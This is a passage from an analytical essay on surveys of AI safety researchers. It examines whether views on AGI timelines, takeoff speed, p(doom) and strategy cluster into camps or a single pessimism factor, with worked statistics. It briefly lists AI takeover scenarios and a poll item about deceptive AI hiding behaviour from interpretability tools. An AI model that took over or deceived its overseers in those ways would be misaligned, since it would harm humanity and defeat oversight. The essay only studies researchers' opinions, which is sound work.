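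Heninger's other evidence was a graph Bensinger had posted on Twitter, showing some correlation between two doom-related questions. The distribution also looked surprisingly bimodal, as if most people's p(doom) were close to either 0 or 1. The graph carried a warning that it was "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors". Heninger didn't consider it strong evidence even if it was accurate, and said he would want more than two questions before concluding that a general factor existed.

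The machine-learning researchers were not split in this way. According to AI Impacts, 25% of them put no probability on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, 48% put at least 10% on it, and the average was 14%. With an average that low, at most about 12% of respondents could have answered 90% or more, so over a third must have answered between 10% and 90%. There may still be a small group at the most pessimistic end. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, lined up every respondent's answer and noticed a block of very pessimistic people who had not been there in 2016.

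Two peaks wouldn't confirm Heninger's hypothesis, because a general factor of doom could produce either "One line" or "Two groups" among the invented respondents, depending on how many were very gloomy or very cheerful.

### Why careful forecasters' answers should also correlate

When Heninger's essay appeared on LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) should be heavily correlated, and that he was a bit surprised they weren't more so. The world has less time to prepare if AGI comes soon, and less time to react and correct mistakes if takeoff is fast. Both make catastrophe more likely, so someone who expects both ought to have a higher p(doom). A correlation among the three would then show only that people's forecasts are consistent.

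The connection between timelines and takeoff speed is less straightforward because two effects produce opposite correlations. In a slow takeoff, AI speeds up research well before AGI exists, which brings AGI closer. But if AGI needs an enormous amount of training, it will take longer to arrive and AI will approach it more gradually. Kokotajlo thought this second effect was stronger, so short timelines should go with fast takeoffs. Heninger had understood Christiano to believe the reverse. Kokotajlo thought that view would be mistaken but doubted that Christiano held it, because he remembered Christiano saying that AGI by 2030 would probably mean an extremely fast takeoff. If forecasters do disagree about which effect is stronger, their opposite correlations could cancel out, and a survey might find no correlation even though everyone had thought carefully.

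A commenter called leogao extended Kokotajlo's point to the rest of the list, arguing that many of the nine questions approach the same underlying model from different directions and that randomly chosen answers may not make sense together. In a footnote, Heninger suggested an exercise that could help check this. A writer picks "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each question, then tries to describe a plausible future that fits. If writers can do this for nearly all 512 combinations, few sets of answers are inconsistent, and strong correlations need some other explanation. If they fail for most combinations, we should expect sensible people's answers to be correlated.

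leogao also answered all nine questions, and six of the answers were pessimistic. They included fast takeoff, great difficulty in making an AGI corrigible, and a chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But leogao did not expect it to be hard to teach an AI values, thought that simple failures were arguably happening already, and considered it relatively easy to design good governance as long as one ignored the problem of enforcing it. A mood alone would not easily produce that combination. Of course, this is one volunteer who had just read an essay warning people against answering by mood.

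### Which answers belong together

Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, tried to separate the correlations that make sense from those that don't. He began with the view that current research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. Someone who believes this has good reason to be pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination. But Korzekwa could not see why it should also lead strongly to four other beliefs that he associated with doomy people:

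- Even a frightening accident would not improve anyone's behaviour.
- Somebody will pour resources into building AGI however hard others try to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, meaning systems that do only particular tasks, makes practically no difference to the outcome.
- The cost of computing will keep falling at about the usual rate.

The people Korzekwa had in mind thought institutions were incapable of coordinating at all, not just that they would run out of time. Kokotajlo basically agreed that these four beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff, and said that measuring the actual correlations would help show how much bias there is. The belief about computing costs is probably the weakest of Korzekwa's examples, since cheaper computing should bring AGI sooner.

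The same reasoning can be applied to Heninger's list. These are ten of the 36 pairs:

| Pair | Reason for a correlation, apart from mood |
|---|---|
| Takeoff and warnings | Strong. A sudden takeoff leaves little time for minor failures to come first. |
| Takeoff and extinction | Strong. People have less time to stop an AI that nobody has aligned. |
| Fragility of values and extinction | Strong. If small errors in values are disastrous, an unaligned AI is more dangerous. |
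| Teaching values and corrigibility | Fairly strong. Both depend on how well training controls what an AI tries to do. |
| Designing and enforcing governance | Moderate. Ignorance about AI would make both harder, but good rules can still be unenforceable. |
| Timelines and enforcing governance | Moderate. Governments need time to pass laws and train inspectors. |
| Timelines and extinction | Weak. The question assumes that nobody solves alignment, so it matters less how long they had to try. |
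| Timelines and fragility of values | None. The date of AGI has no bearing on whether similar ethical systems are similarly good. |
| Fragility of values and designing governance | Almost none. One is about ethics and the other about institutions. |
| Corrigibility and enforcing governance | None, unless machines and institutions are hard to control for the same reasons. |

The last four pairs best test Heninger's hypothesis. His three spot checks were less useful because they all paired timelines with takeoff or extinction, where Kokotajlo's argument also predicts correlations. If those correlations really are missing among machine-learning researchers, that counts against Kokotajlo's explanation as much as against a shared mood. Unlike the extinction question on Heninger's list, the one in the survey didn't assume that alignment remains unsolved.

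Two answers can also correlate because each is reasonably connected to a third. Suppose answers about timelines and takeoff correlate at 0.6, takeoff and warnings also correlate at 0.6, and timelines affect warnings only through takeoff. If the relationships are linear, timelines and warnings will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A mood that influenced all three answers equally could instead make all three correlations 0.6. A surveyor should therefore check whether correlations weaken as the connection between questions becomes less direct.

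Even a correlation between answers about corrigibility and enforcement wouldn't show why someone is pessimistic about both machines and governments. Korzekwa noted that someone might believe that aligning anything is difficult, whether an AI, an institution or a civilisation. This belief would make many answers pessimistic at once, as a mood would, but the person might have good reasons for it.

Heninger also wanted to know whether pessimism about one field goes with pessimism about others. Forecasts from a 2022 tournament could help answer this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the institute asked participants about risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI. Hadshar and the institute report that there were 169 participants, 80 with a strong forecasting record and 89 experts. Someone's views on AI takeoff should have little influence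 on their forecast of nuclear war, so a correlation between the two would be better explained by a general mood than by a detailed model of AI, though low confidence in governments could also cause it.

### Remedies that compete with one another

A commenter, Ape in the coat, attributed the climate result to policy preferences rather than mood. This commenter argued that experts who think current efforts are inadequate usually prefer another policy and see the expected damage as a reason to adopt it. They discount geoengineering because it competes with that policy. Another commenter, sanxiyn, objected that no single policy can solve climate change. sanxiyn estimated that even closing every coal power station would remove at most 20% of emissions, so there should be room for geoengineering as well. Ape in the coat replied that the preferred policy could be a package of emission cuts, which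 would matter less the better geoengineering worked.

Surveys of climate experts give this explanation some support. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour?*, found that all the experts they surveyed put cutting emissions ahead of removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight. *Determining our climate policy future* lists moral hazard, the danger that a fallback option makes people less willing to cut emissions, among the reasons some researchers reject geoengineering altogether. In a New Scientist poll summarised in SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM*, 68% of 120 climate researchers named reduced support for emission cuts as one of the most serious risks of solar geoengineering. More named social or political consequences (72%), environmental damage (74%) and unknown consequences (80%), so competition between remedies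 is probably only part of the explanation.

Ape in the coat thought that people in AI safety who hope researchers will solve the technical problem of alignment are pessimistic about regulation. This leads to a different prediction from Heninger's. If people mainly discount the remedies they don't favour, those who think alignment is tractable should be more pessimistic about governance, and supporters of regulation should be more pessimistic about alignment. Pessimism about the two would then be negatively correlated, whereas a general factor of doom would make the correlation positive.

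### Sixteen worries among the public

The clearest evidence of a single scale comes from the general public. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Positly. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included low-quality AI content, plagiarism, job losses, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. About half the participants saw only one-sentence definitions, while the rest also saw longer descriptions with examples, but the longer descriptions made no significant difference to how worried people were.

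All 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average r of 0.48. The researchers then ran a factor analysis and found one dominant factor with about 50% of the variance, meaning half of the variation in the answers. Travis M. presents the correlations and the factor as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but they are nearly the same piece. If k questions all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest share of the variance that a single scale can take up is

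share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

With 16 questions and a correlation of 0.48, the first factor accounts for 8.2 divided by 16, or 51%, of the variance. With no correlations, it would account for 1 divided by 16, or about 6%. So members of the public who worry more about one thing tend to worry more about the others, but we learn no more about the cause from the factor analysis than from the correlations.

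The other half of the variance includes random error and opinions about particular issues. More conservative participants were a little less worried about AI increasing inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), though their overall level of concern was no different.

Researchers' forecasts might not follow the same pattern, for several reasons. Participants rated all 16 concerns on the same scale, and some people tend to choose high numbers on any question, which is enough to make answers correlate. This habit would affect forecasts less, because a date, a probability and the length of a takeoff are given in different units. Concern also combines how likely something seems with how bad it would be, so a forecaster may put the chance of extinction at 1% and still be extremely concerned about it. Finally, most of the 16 concerns have little to do with catastrophe,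 so the result largely shows that people who worry about harms such as deepfakes also worry about others such as job losses.

Researchers who study each question separately might give less correlated answers than the public, while those who derive all their answers from one model, as leogao does, might give more correlated ones. Only 10 of the 403 participants described themselves as experts on AI, far too few to show how expertise affects the correlation.

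## The case that people mix views across the supposed camps

A person can want governments to halt AI development, work on fine-tuning today's models, and think AGI is decades away. If such combinations are common in AI safety, neither two camps nor one scale of pessimism describes the field. People may disagree sharply on every question, but knowing someone's answer to one would barely help us predict their answer to another, as in the "No pattern" case for the eight invented respondents.

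Testing directly whether people mix views across camps requires each person's answers to several questions. Most surveys have published only totals for each question, so the argument relies on majority opinions that seem to belong to opposite camps, and on a few individuals who visibly combine such opinions.

### Wanting a pause and working on today's models

The best-known example is AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly two-thirds of respondents backed "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Yet respondents generally rejected the idea that people should not do alignment research if it might also make AI systems more capable. They also generally denied that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

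A stereotypical doomer wants AI development to stop and regards anything that makes AI more capable as part of the problem, even if the motive is safety. A stereotypical prosaic researcher improves today's models, accepts that this may help capabilities a little, and sees no need for a pause. The majority of AE Studio's respondents sided with the doomer on the pause and with the prosaic researcher on capabilities. Their other answers were just as mixed:

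| Question | Prevailing answer | Stereotype it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI development pause or slow dramatically? | Yes | Doomer |
| Is alignment research acceptable if it might advance capabilities? | Yes | Prosaic |
| Is current research on track to solve alignment? | No | Doomer |
| Which research is most promising? | Testing models and studying their inner workings, then prosaic methods such as fine-tuning. Theory came last. | Prosaic |
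| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Probably not | Prosaic, if either |
| Will researchers make significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Prosaic |

Berg and colleagues think respondents approve of research that might also advance capabilities because companies are already advancing capabilities so fast that alignment researchers can add little. On that reasoning, the speed of progress is a reason to want it slowed and also a reason for safety researchers not to worry about contributing to it. A respondent can therefore hold both views consistently, even though the combination doesn't fit the stereotypes.

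But two majorities don't have to consist of the same people. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 65 back a pause and 65 accept research that might advance capabilities. The first figure is close to AE Studio's. The second is invented, because the write-up doesn't state it. These totals fit very different populations:

| | Stereotypes as common as possible | Answers unrelated | Stereotypes absent |
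|---|---|---|---|
| Back a pause and accept the research | 30 | 42 | 65 |
| Back a pause and reject the research (doomer) | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Don't back a pause and accept the research (prosaic) | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Don't back a pause and reject the research | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| **Correlation between backing a pause and accepting the research** | **−0.54** | **0** | **1** |

At least 30 of the 100 must support a pause and also accept the research, so the totals rule out a field made up entirely of the two stereotypes. But they are consistent with a field in which 70% fit one stereotype or the other and 30% are in between.

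The list of most common answers also does not necessarily describe the typical researcher. If 60% of people gave each of the six answers, and the answers were unrelated, only about 5% would give all six (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047).

Readers could replace the invented table with a real one, because AE Studio published every respondent's anonymised answers, along with the code for its analysis tool, in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. The write-up mostly links opinions to temperament, which doesn't show whether one opinion about AI predicts another. A program that predicted positions from personality and moral values did better than chance, and its predictions about the pause relied most on how much a respondent valued individual liberty. Researchers who discounted future rewards more steeply were slightly keener on theoretical work, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for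 less than 4% of the variation.

The headline figure is also open to doubt. A commenter on the effective altruism forum pointed out that the statement about the pause combines two options, halting development or slowing it. AE Studio replied that it wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable, and that the "or" did no harm for that purpose. But the wording matters for identifying camps, because people who want a complete halt and people who would settle for slower progress give the same answer. Even a bitter split between them would not show up in the results.

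Kai Williams, who took the survey, noticed that around 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with around 75% of those who hadn't. He wasn't sure he had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. He had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part largely for the donation. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had mentioned a connection with the programme, and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work. Most respondents in both groups supported a pause, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on who counts as a researcher.

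### What researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio also asked respondents to guess how the alignment community as a whole would answer. They accurately guessed which research their colleagues found promising. But they expected the community to see capabilities and alignment work as incompatible, which it generally didn't, and to predict AGI within five years, which most respondents didn't. They also underestimated how hopeful the community was about making progress on alignment.

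In all three cases, respondents thought their colleagues were closer to the doomer stereotype than those colleagues said they were. This weakens the case for distinct camps, which depends heavily on insiders' descriptions of one another. Researchers may know what their colleagues work on from reading papers but infer what everybody believes from a few people who post a lot. A camp could then seem large to everyone in the field even though few people belonged to it.

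However, Berg and colleagues compared these guesses with the answers of 125 volunteers rather than the opinions of the whole community. If the more pessimistic researchers stayed away, the guesses may have been more accurate than they look. Respondents who named their employers came from some two dozen organisations and programmes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but not MIRI. People asked about "the community as a whole" might reasonably have had MIRI in mind.

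Respondents also could not describe any camps they saw, because each could give only one rating for the whole community. Someone who believed that half their colleagues strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed would probably have chosen the midpoint, as would someone who believed that nobody had an opinion. Berg and colleagues suggest that a future tool could let people predict the full distribution of answers. Those predictions would show whether researchers perceive two camps, and comparing them with the actual distribution would show whether they are right.

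### How a catastrophe would happen

People who agree that AI is dangerous may still have very different dangers in mind. For Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then estimated how likely it was to have happened in each of these ways:

- A single hostile AI system rapidly became capable enough to take over the world.
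- Several AI systems learned during training to seek influence, and humans eventually died out or lost all control of the future.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence.
- Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war between humans.
- People deliberately misused AI in some other way.
- Something else happened.

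The survey dates from August 2020, before chatbots brought AI to wide public attention. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the first five scenarios and 20% for "something else", but individual answers varied widely. Each of the five scenarios received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three.

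The 96% figure is less striking than it sounds, because six probabilities that add up to 100% average just under 17%, and they must be spread quite evenly for all of them to exceed 10%. Anyone who puts 50% on one scenario has 50% left for the other five, so at least one of those must get 10% or less.

Clarke and colleagues offer a better measure, the average distance between individual answers and the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the scenario. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps that each put 100% on a different scenario. The mean for every scenario would then be 16.7%. One sixth of respondents would be 83.3 points from it and the rest 16.7 points from it, so the average distance would be about 28 points.

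The real answers were much less polarised than that, but most real camps are also less polarised. Suppose each of the six camps puts 50% on its favourite scenario and 10% on each of the others. The mean is still 16.7%, but now one sixth of respondents are 33.3 points away from it and the rest are 6.7 points away. The average distance is about 11 points, well within the range the survey found. The comparison therefore rules out six camps with extreme views, but the answers could still come from six camps with clear favourites.

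Bensinger asked whether researchers who thought one scenario likely also tended to think particular others likely. Clarke replied that some scenarios were correlated, but only weakly. This is one of the few results that compare answers from the same person, and it counts against an obvious division between researchers who fear AI systems with the wrong goals and those who fear people with powerful tools. If researchers were divided that way, the first three scenarios would be strongly correlated with one another, and so would war and misuse.

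Weak correlations aren't evidence against a larger number of camps. When six answers must add up to 100% and vary equally, the correlations between them average −1/(6 − 1), or −0.2. Six equal camps, each with a different favourite scenario, would produce a correlation of −0.2 between every pair of answers. Clarke also warned that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey hadn't told people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour.

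Other answers suggest that few respondents were defending a doctrine. Their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the first scenario, the classic story associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals, midway between the two sides. However, few respondents may have held this middle view (see "Two groups").

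A larger and more recent study found even more scattered priorities, though among AI experts in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. The experts also chose, from 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of lists, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

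If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been on 12.5% of lists. If there had been two equal camps, each choosing its own three risks, six risks would each have been on 50% of lists. The actual figures are closer to the random ones. But some of the 24 risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon could belong under either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% chose. A camp worried about catastrophic misuse could split its votes between the two, and these figures would not show it as a camp. The researchers have published the data, so others could check which risks tend to appear on the same lists.

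### People who fit neither description

Interviews reveal how people combine views that questionnaires record separately. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI would arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected and concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

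Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, while four thought it would be quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly disagreed. Four thought a very rapid takeoff was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The counts on each question add up to less than 17 because many subjects came up in only some of the interviews.

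David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to superhuman AI systems running amok in less than a month, which puts him near the Orthodox end of Aaronson's list. But he also said that the underlying problem was humanity's inability to coordinate, and compared it to decades of inaction on climate change. That is almost exactly how Aaronson describes the Reform view. The two views are compatible, because a world that can't coordinate may abandon its safeguards under geopolitical pressure, and the final stage may then be very quick.

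Adam Gleave doubted that developers could reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, since they might run out of training data. Despite these doubts about today's methods, he thought that even an AI no cleverer than himself could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply. He and Krueger, like the readers who took some points from each side of Aaronson's list, are hard to place in a camp without ignoring much of what they said.

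Examples like these would be expected in this sample, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and nobody from MIRI was available. MIRI is the organisation most closely associated with one supposed camp, so its absence makes that camp harder to find.

The interviews also contain a hint of two sides. Asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, some experts complained of too much theory, extreme views that put people off, and unhelpful calls for a pause. Others complained that the community had supported the leading AI companies, lacked independent thought and neglected policy. One reader thought these were two sides complaining about each other, and guessed that the two sets of complaints came from different people. The published summary doesn't link the complaints to individuals, so we can't tell from it whether he was right. If he was, the experts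 may hold a mix of views about AI but be much more predictable in whom they blame.

### Two groups on one question

People can also split into opposing groups on one subject and mix across those groups on the next. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), which wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, published polls in 2026 that seem to show this. A panel of 14 named researchers first rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale. Users of the effective altruism forum then voted on those statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. The table gives the average answer from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree) where CaML reports it, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around the average. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

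| Statement | Forum users | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. | Two opposing groups, SD 3.1 | Answers on both sides |
| Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes. | 89% agreed, average +2.4, SD 1.9 | Not asked |
| Research on s-risks from AI is on track. | 3 of 73 agreed, average −2.0 | Also disagreed |
| Extra work on s-risks is more important than extra work on existential risks. | Average −1.2 | Average +1.2, SD 3.2 |
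| Deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings. | 84% agreed | Average +0.4, SD 2.6 |

CaML bases its description of "two opposing camps" on the shape of the plotted votes. The SD of 3.1 wouldn't establish this on its own, because votes spread evenly over the scale would also have an SD of about 3. But the shape may partly reflect two readings of the statement. CaML noticed that people who agreed tended to mean that the field neglects non-human suffering relative to how much of it there is, while people who disagreed tended to mean that the field pays it more attention than most of society does. A person can believe both, so some voters on opposite sides may not actually disagree.

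Readers described other ambiguities in comments on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the post where people voted. One wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what the pollsters meant.

The panel and the forum users differed mostly because of who was on the panel. A commenter, Howie Lempel, counted about five members who seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two others who focused particularly on suffering. CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards s-risks and said it could make this clearer. The forum users selected themselves too, although CaML also advertised the polls to readers of LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten.

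The groups that divide over non-human suffering don't correspond in any obvious way to doomers and prosaic researchers. Both sides of that divide must also include many people who want compassionate AI, since 89% of voters did. But this agreement doesn't show that people mix views across camps, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't help tell camps apart, just as asking whether murder is wrong wouldn't separate socialists from conservatives. To find out whether the division over non-human suffering extends to other subjects, we would need to know how the same people voted on other statements that divided opinion, but CaML reports each statement separately.

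### What averages and weak correlations can hide

A middling average can hide divided opinion, as a dispute over AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists shows. About 30% of respondents thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, which aim to benefit the far future, had been good, and about 35% disagreed. AE Studio called the movement lukewarm, but a critic with data from a larger survey objected that it was divided. That survey found a bimodal split on whether the far future is the most important consideration in doing good, and more involved respondents gave higher priority to longtermist causes.

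AE Studio replied that it would have written "divided" if its own results had looked bimodal, but they didn't. Both sides may have been right about their own data, since the questions and samples were different. In the critic's data, support for animal welfare was about as strongly associated with support for biosecurity as with support for fighting global poverty. That would be surprising if effective altruists fell into two camps, because biosecurity is a longtermist cause and people usually count animal welfare as a cause for those who focus on the present.

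Averages of probabilities have the same problem. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average, if governments and companies carried on as usual. That average could mean that nearly everyone said about 20%, or that about a fifth of them were almost certain of a catastrophe and the rest almost certain there wouldn't be one.

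Even a low correlation between two answers from the same person is not conclusive, because careless answers and vague questions make people look more mixed than they are. If the reliability of a question is the correlation we would get by asking the same people twice, assuming that they hadn't changed their minds, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

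Suppose people's real views on two subjects have a very strong correlation of 0.8, but each question has a reliability of only 0.5. The survey will find a correlation of 0.4, and many respondents will appear to combine views from opposite camps only because they misread a question. None of these surveys has published a reliability for its questions about AI. Asking about each subject in two or three ways would help distinguish real mixing from error. If people answered consistently within each subject but still gave unrelated answers across subjects, the mixing would be real.

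## How closely timelines, pessimism and preferred strategies go together

If everyone who expected AGI soon also had a high p(doom) and wanted the same policies, we could predict most of a person's views from a single answer. How accurate such predictions are depends on how strongly timelines, p(doom) and preferred strategy are correlated. The most direct evidence from people who work on AI safety is a survey of only 59 of them. It gives a figure for the correlation between timelines and p(doom) and a rough indication of the one between timelines and strategy, but no figure for the one between p(doom) and strategy.

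The respondents to this February 2026 survey were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The summit's guest list drew criticism.

| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
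| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2034.3 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The risk question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include a nuclear war, for example, and at least one did. For people who worry mainly about AI, their answers are still close to p(doom).

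The most common risk estimates were between 20% and 29%. The organisers also noticed a second cluster at 50% and above, with nine people at 70% or more. Some of this second cluster may be due to rounding, since 50% is a natural answer for anyone who is very unsure.

### Timelines and p(doom)

Summit respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the year a respondent expected AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25, so a linear relationship between the two accounts for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in risk estimates.

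The standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24.2 percentage points. If someone expected AGI one standard deviation earlier than average, we would predict their risk estimate to be about 6 points above average (0.25 × 24.2). But actual answers would still scatter around these predictions with a standard deviation of 23.4 points, so knowing the date would barely improve our guess.

Kokotajlo has argued that the two should be heavily correlated, and −0.25 is well short of that. However, a sample of 59 people can't establish the strength of a correlation at all precisely. To see how uncertain a correlation is, statisticians usually convert it to a quantity z, whose sampling error is easier to calculate:

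z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n respondents, the 95% interval for z extends 1.96 / √(n − 3) in each direction. Converting both ends back into correlations is the last step.

Suppose the correlation in a survey of 44 people, the size of Bensinger's, is 0.30. Then z is 0.310 and the margin is 1.96 / √41, or 0.306. The interval for z runs from about 0.003 to 0.616, so the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.00 to 0.55. We couldn't tell from such a survey whether the two answers were practically unrelated or quite closely related. The correlations in the table below are hypothetical, except for the summit's.

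| Correlation found | Respondents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44 (Bensinger's survey) | 0.00 to 0.55 |
| **−0.25** | **59 (the summit survey)** | **−0.48 to 0.01** |
| 0.30 | 125 (AE Studio's survey) | 0.13 to 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

If the true correlation were −0.25, a survey of 59 people would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 125 people. The intervals also assume random sampling, and people invited to a summit for leaders are not a random sample.

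Selection could easily have made the correlation weaker than it is in the field as a whole. Half of the respondents put their AGI date between 2031 and 2036, and a narrow range of dates gives any relationship with risk less room to show. If the dates in the whole field were u times as spread out, and the same straight-line relation held with the same scatter around it, the correlation would be

wider r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

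If the dates were twice as spread out, the correlation of −0.25 would become −0.46, and if they were three times as spread out, it would become −0.61. The link between short timelines and high risk may also be weakened by who goes into AI safety. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who do so anyway may be unusually worried about what AGI will do when it comes.

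Differences in how respondents interpreted the questions would further weaken the measured link between timelines and pessimism. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if it contained no humans of today's kind. A third would have given an AGI date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to take longer. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different answers to both questions.

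A single year is also a crude summary of someone's forecast. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. For his colleague Eli Lifland, the corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. When individual forecasts are this wide, two people whose medians are five years apart barely disagree about timing, so that gap gives little reason to expect their p(doom)s to differ.

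### What larger surveys can add

Larger surveys reduce the sampling error, but usually by asking people outside AI safety. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers found that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades in little more than a year, depending on the question. This shift doesn't show whether the people with the shortest timelines were also the most worried. Testing that requires each person's answers about both timelines and worry. Heninger looked briefly at such answers from the 2022 edition and didn't see any correlation. If 1,000 people had answered both questions, even a correlation of 0.1 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.16.

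The same forecasts could show a weak correlation between pessimism and timelines or preferred strategies on one probability scale and a strong one on another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. On an ordinary percentage scale, one in a million and one in a thousand are almost the same number, so the correlation would depend mostly on the people with high estimates. On a logarithmic scale, they are as far apart as 0.1% and 100%, so disagreements among optimists would matter much more.

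Respondents to the LessWrong censuses are closer to the AI safety community. They answer questions about when the singularity will occur (roughly, the point at which AI makes technological change too fast to foresee) and about a catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than 90% of humanity. *2022 Survey Results* reports that the average date for the singularity was the year 9476, but dropping three of the 135 answers lowered it to 2059. A few such extreme answers can almost entirely determine an ordinary correlation, so it would be better to rank respondents on each question and correlate the ranks.

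The catastrophe question had a worse problem, because in the 2023 census its heading referred to the risk of a catastrophe but its text was about the chance of reaching 2100 without one. The median answer was 65%. The organiser corrected the mismatch in the 2024 census, and the median fell to 30%. The 2022 median of 70% suggests that most people in that census had also given the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

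If people's views were the same in 2023 and 2024, we can estimate how many misread the 2023 question. The mean answer in 2024 was a 38.7% chance of a catastrophe, which means a 61.3% chance of avoiding one. The 2023 mean was 57.6%, which is what we would get if about one in six people had followed the heading and everyone else the text. An analyst who relied on the heading would then find a correlation with the wrong sign, so people with short timelines might appear to be the optimists. The correlation would also be no more than about two-thirds of its true size, because each person who answered the opposite question cancels out somebody else.

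Even the corrected question covers catastrophes of every kind, and most census respondents don't work on AI safety. In 2024, only 62 of the 260 people asked about membership in the AI alignment community who gave an answer said they were members, and another 75 said "sorta". Restricting the analysis to those 62 would raise the margin of error to about what it was for the summit.

### p(doom) and strategy

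The summit survey collected both risk estimates and opinions on resource allocation, but its write-up doesn't report how closely they were related. It also had no separate item for slowing or pausing AI, the strategy that people argue about most. One respondent said they would have added one and rated it "much more", because the alternatives looked so fragile. AE Studio did ask alignment researchers about a pause, and two-thirds were in favour, but that result doesn't show whether supporters were more pessimistic than opponents. Field reports correlations between beliefs and priorities among 111 AI experts, most of whom were not safety researchers.

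We can't work out the missing correlation from the other two. If a, b and c are the three correlations among three questions, then c must lie between

a × b − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and a × b + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

At the summit, short timelines correlated at 0.25 with high risk estimates. If they also correlated at 0.40, an invented figure, with wanting more work on a particular danger, the correlation between high risk estimates and wanting that work could still be anything from −0.79 to 0.99. Two correlations have to be very strong before we can infer much about the third from them.

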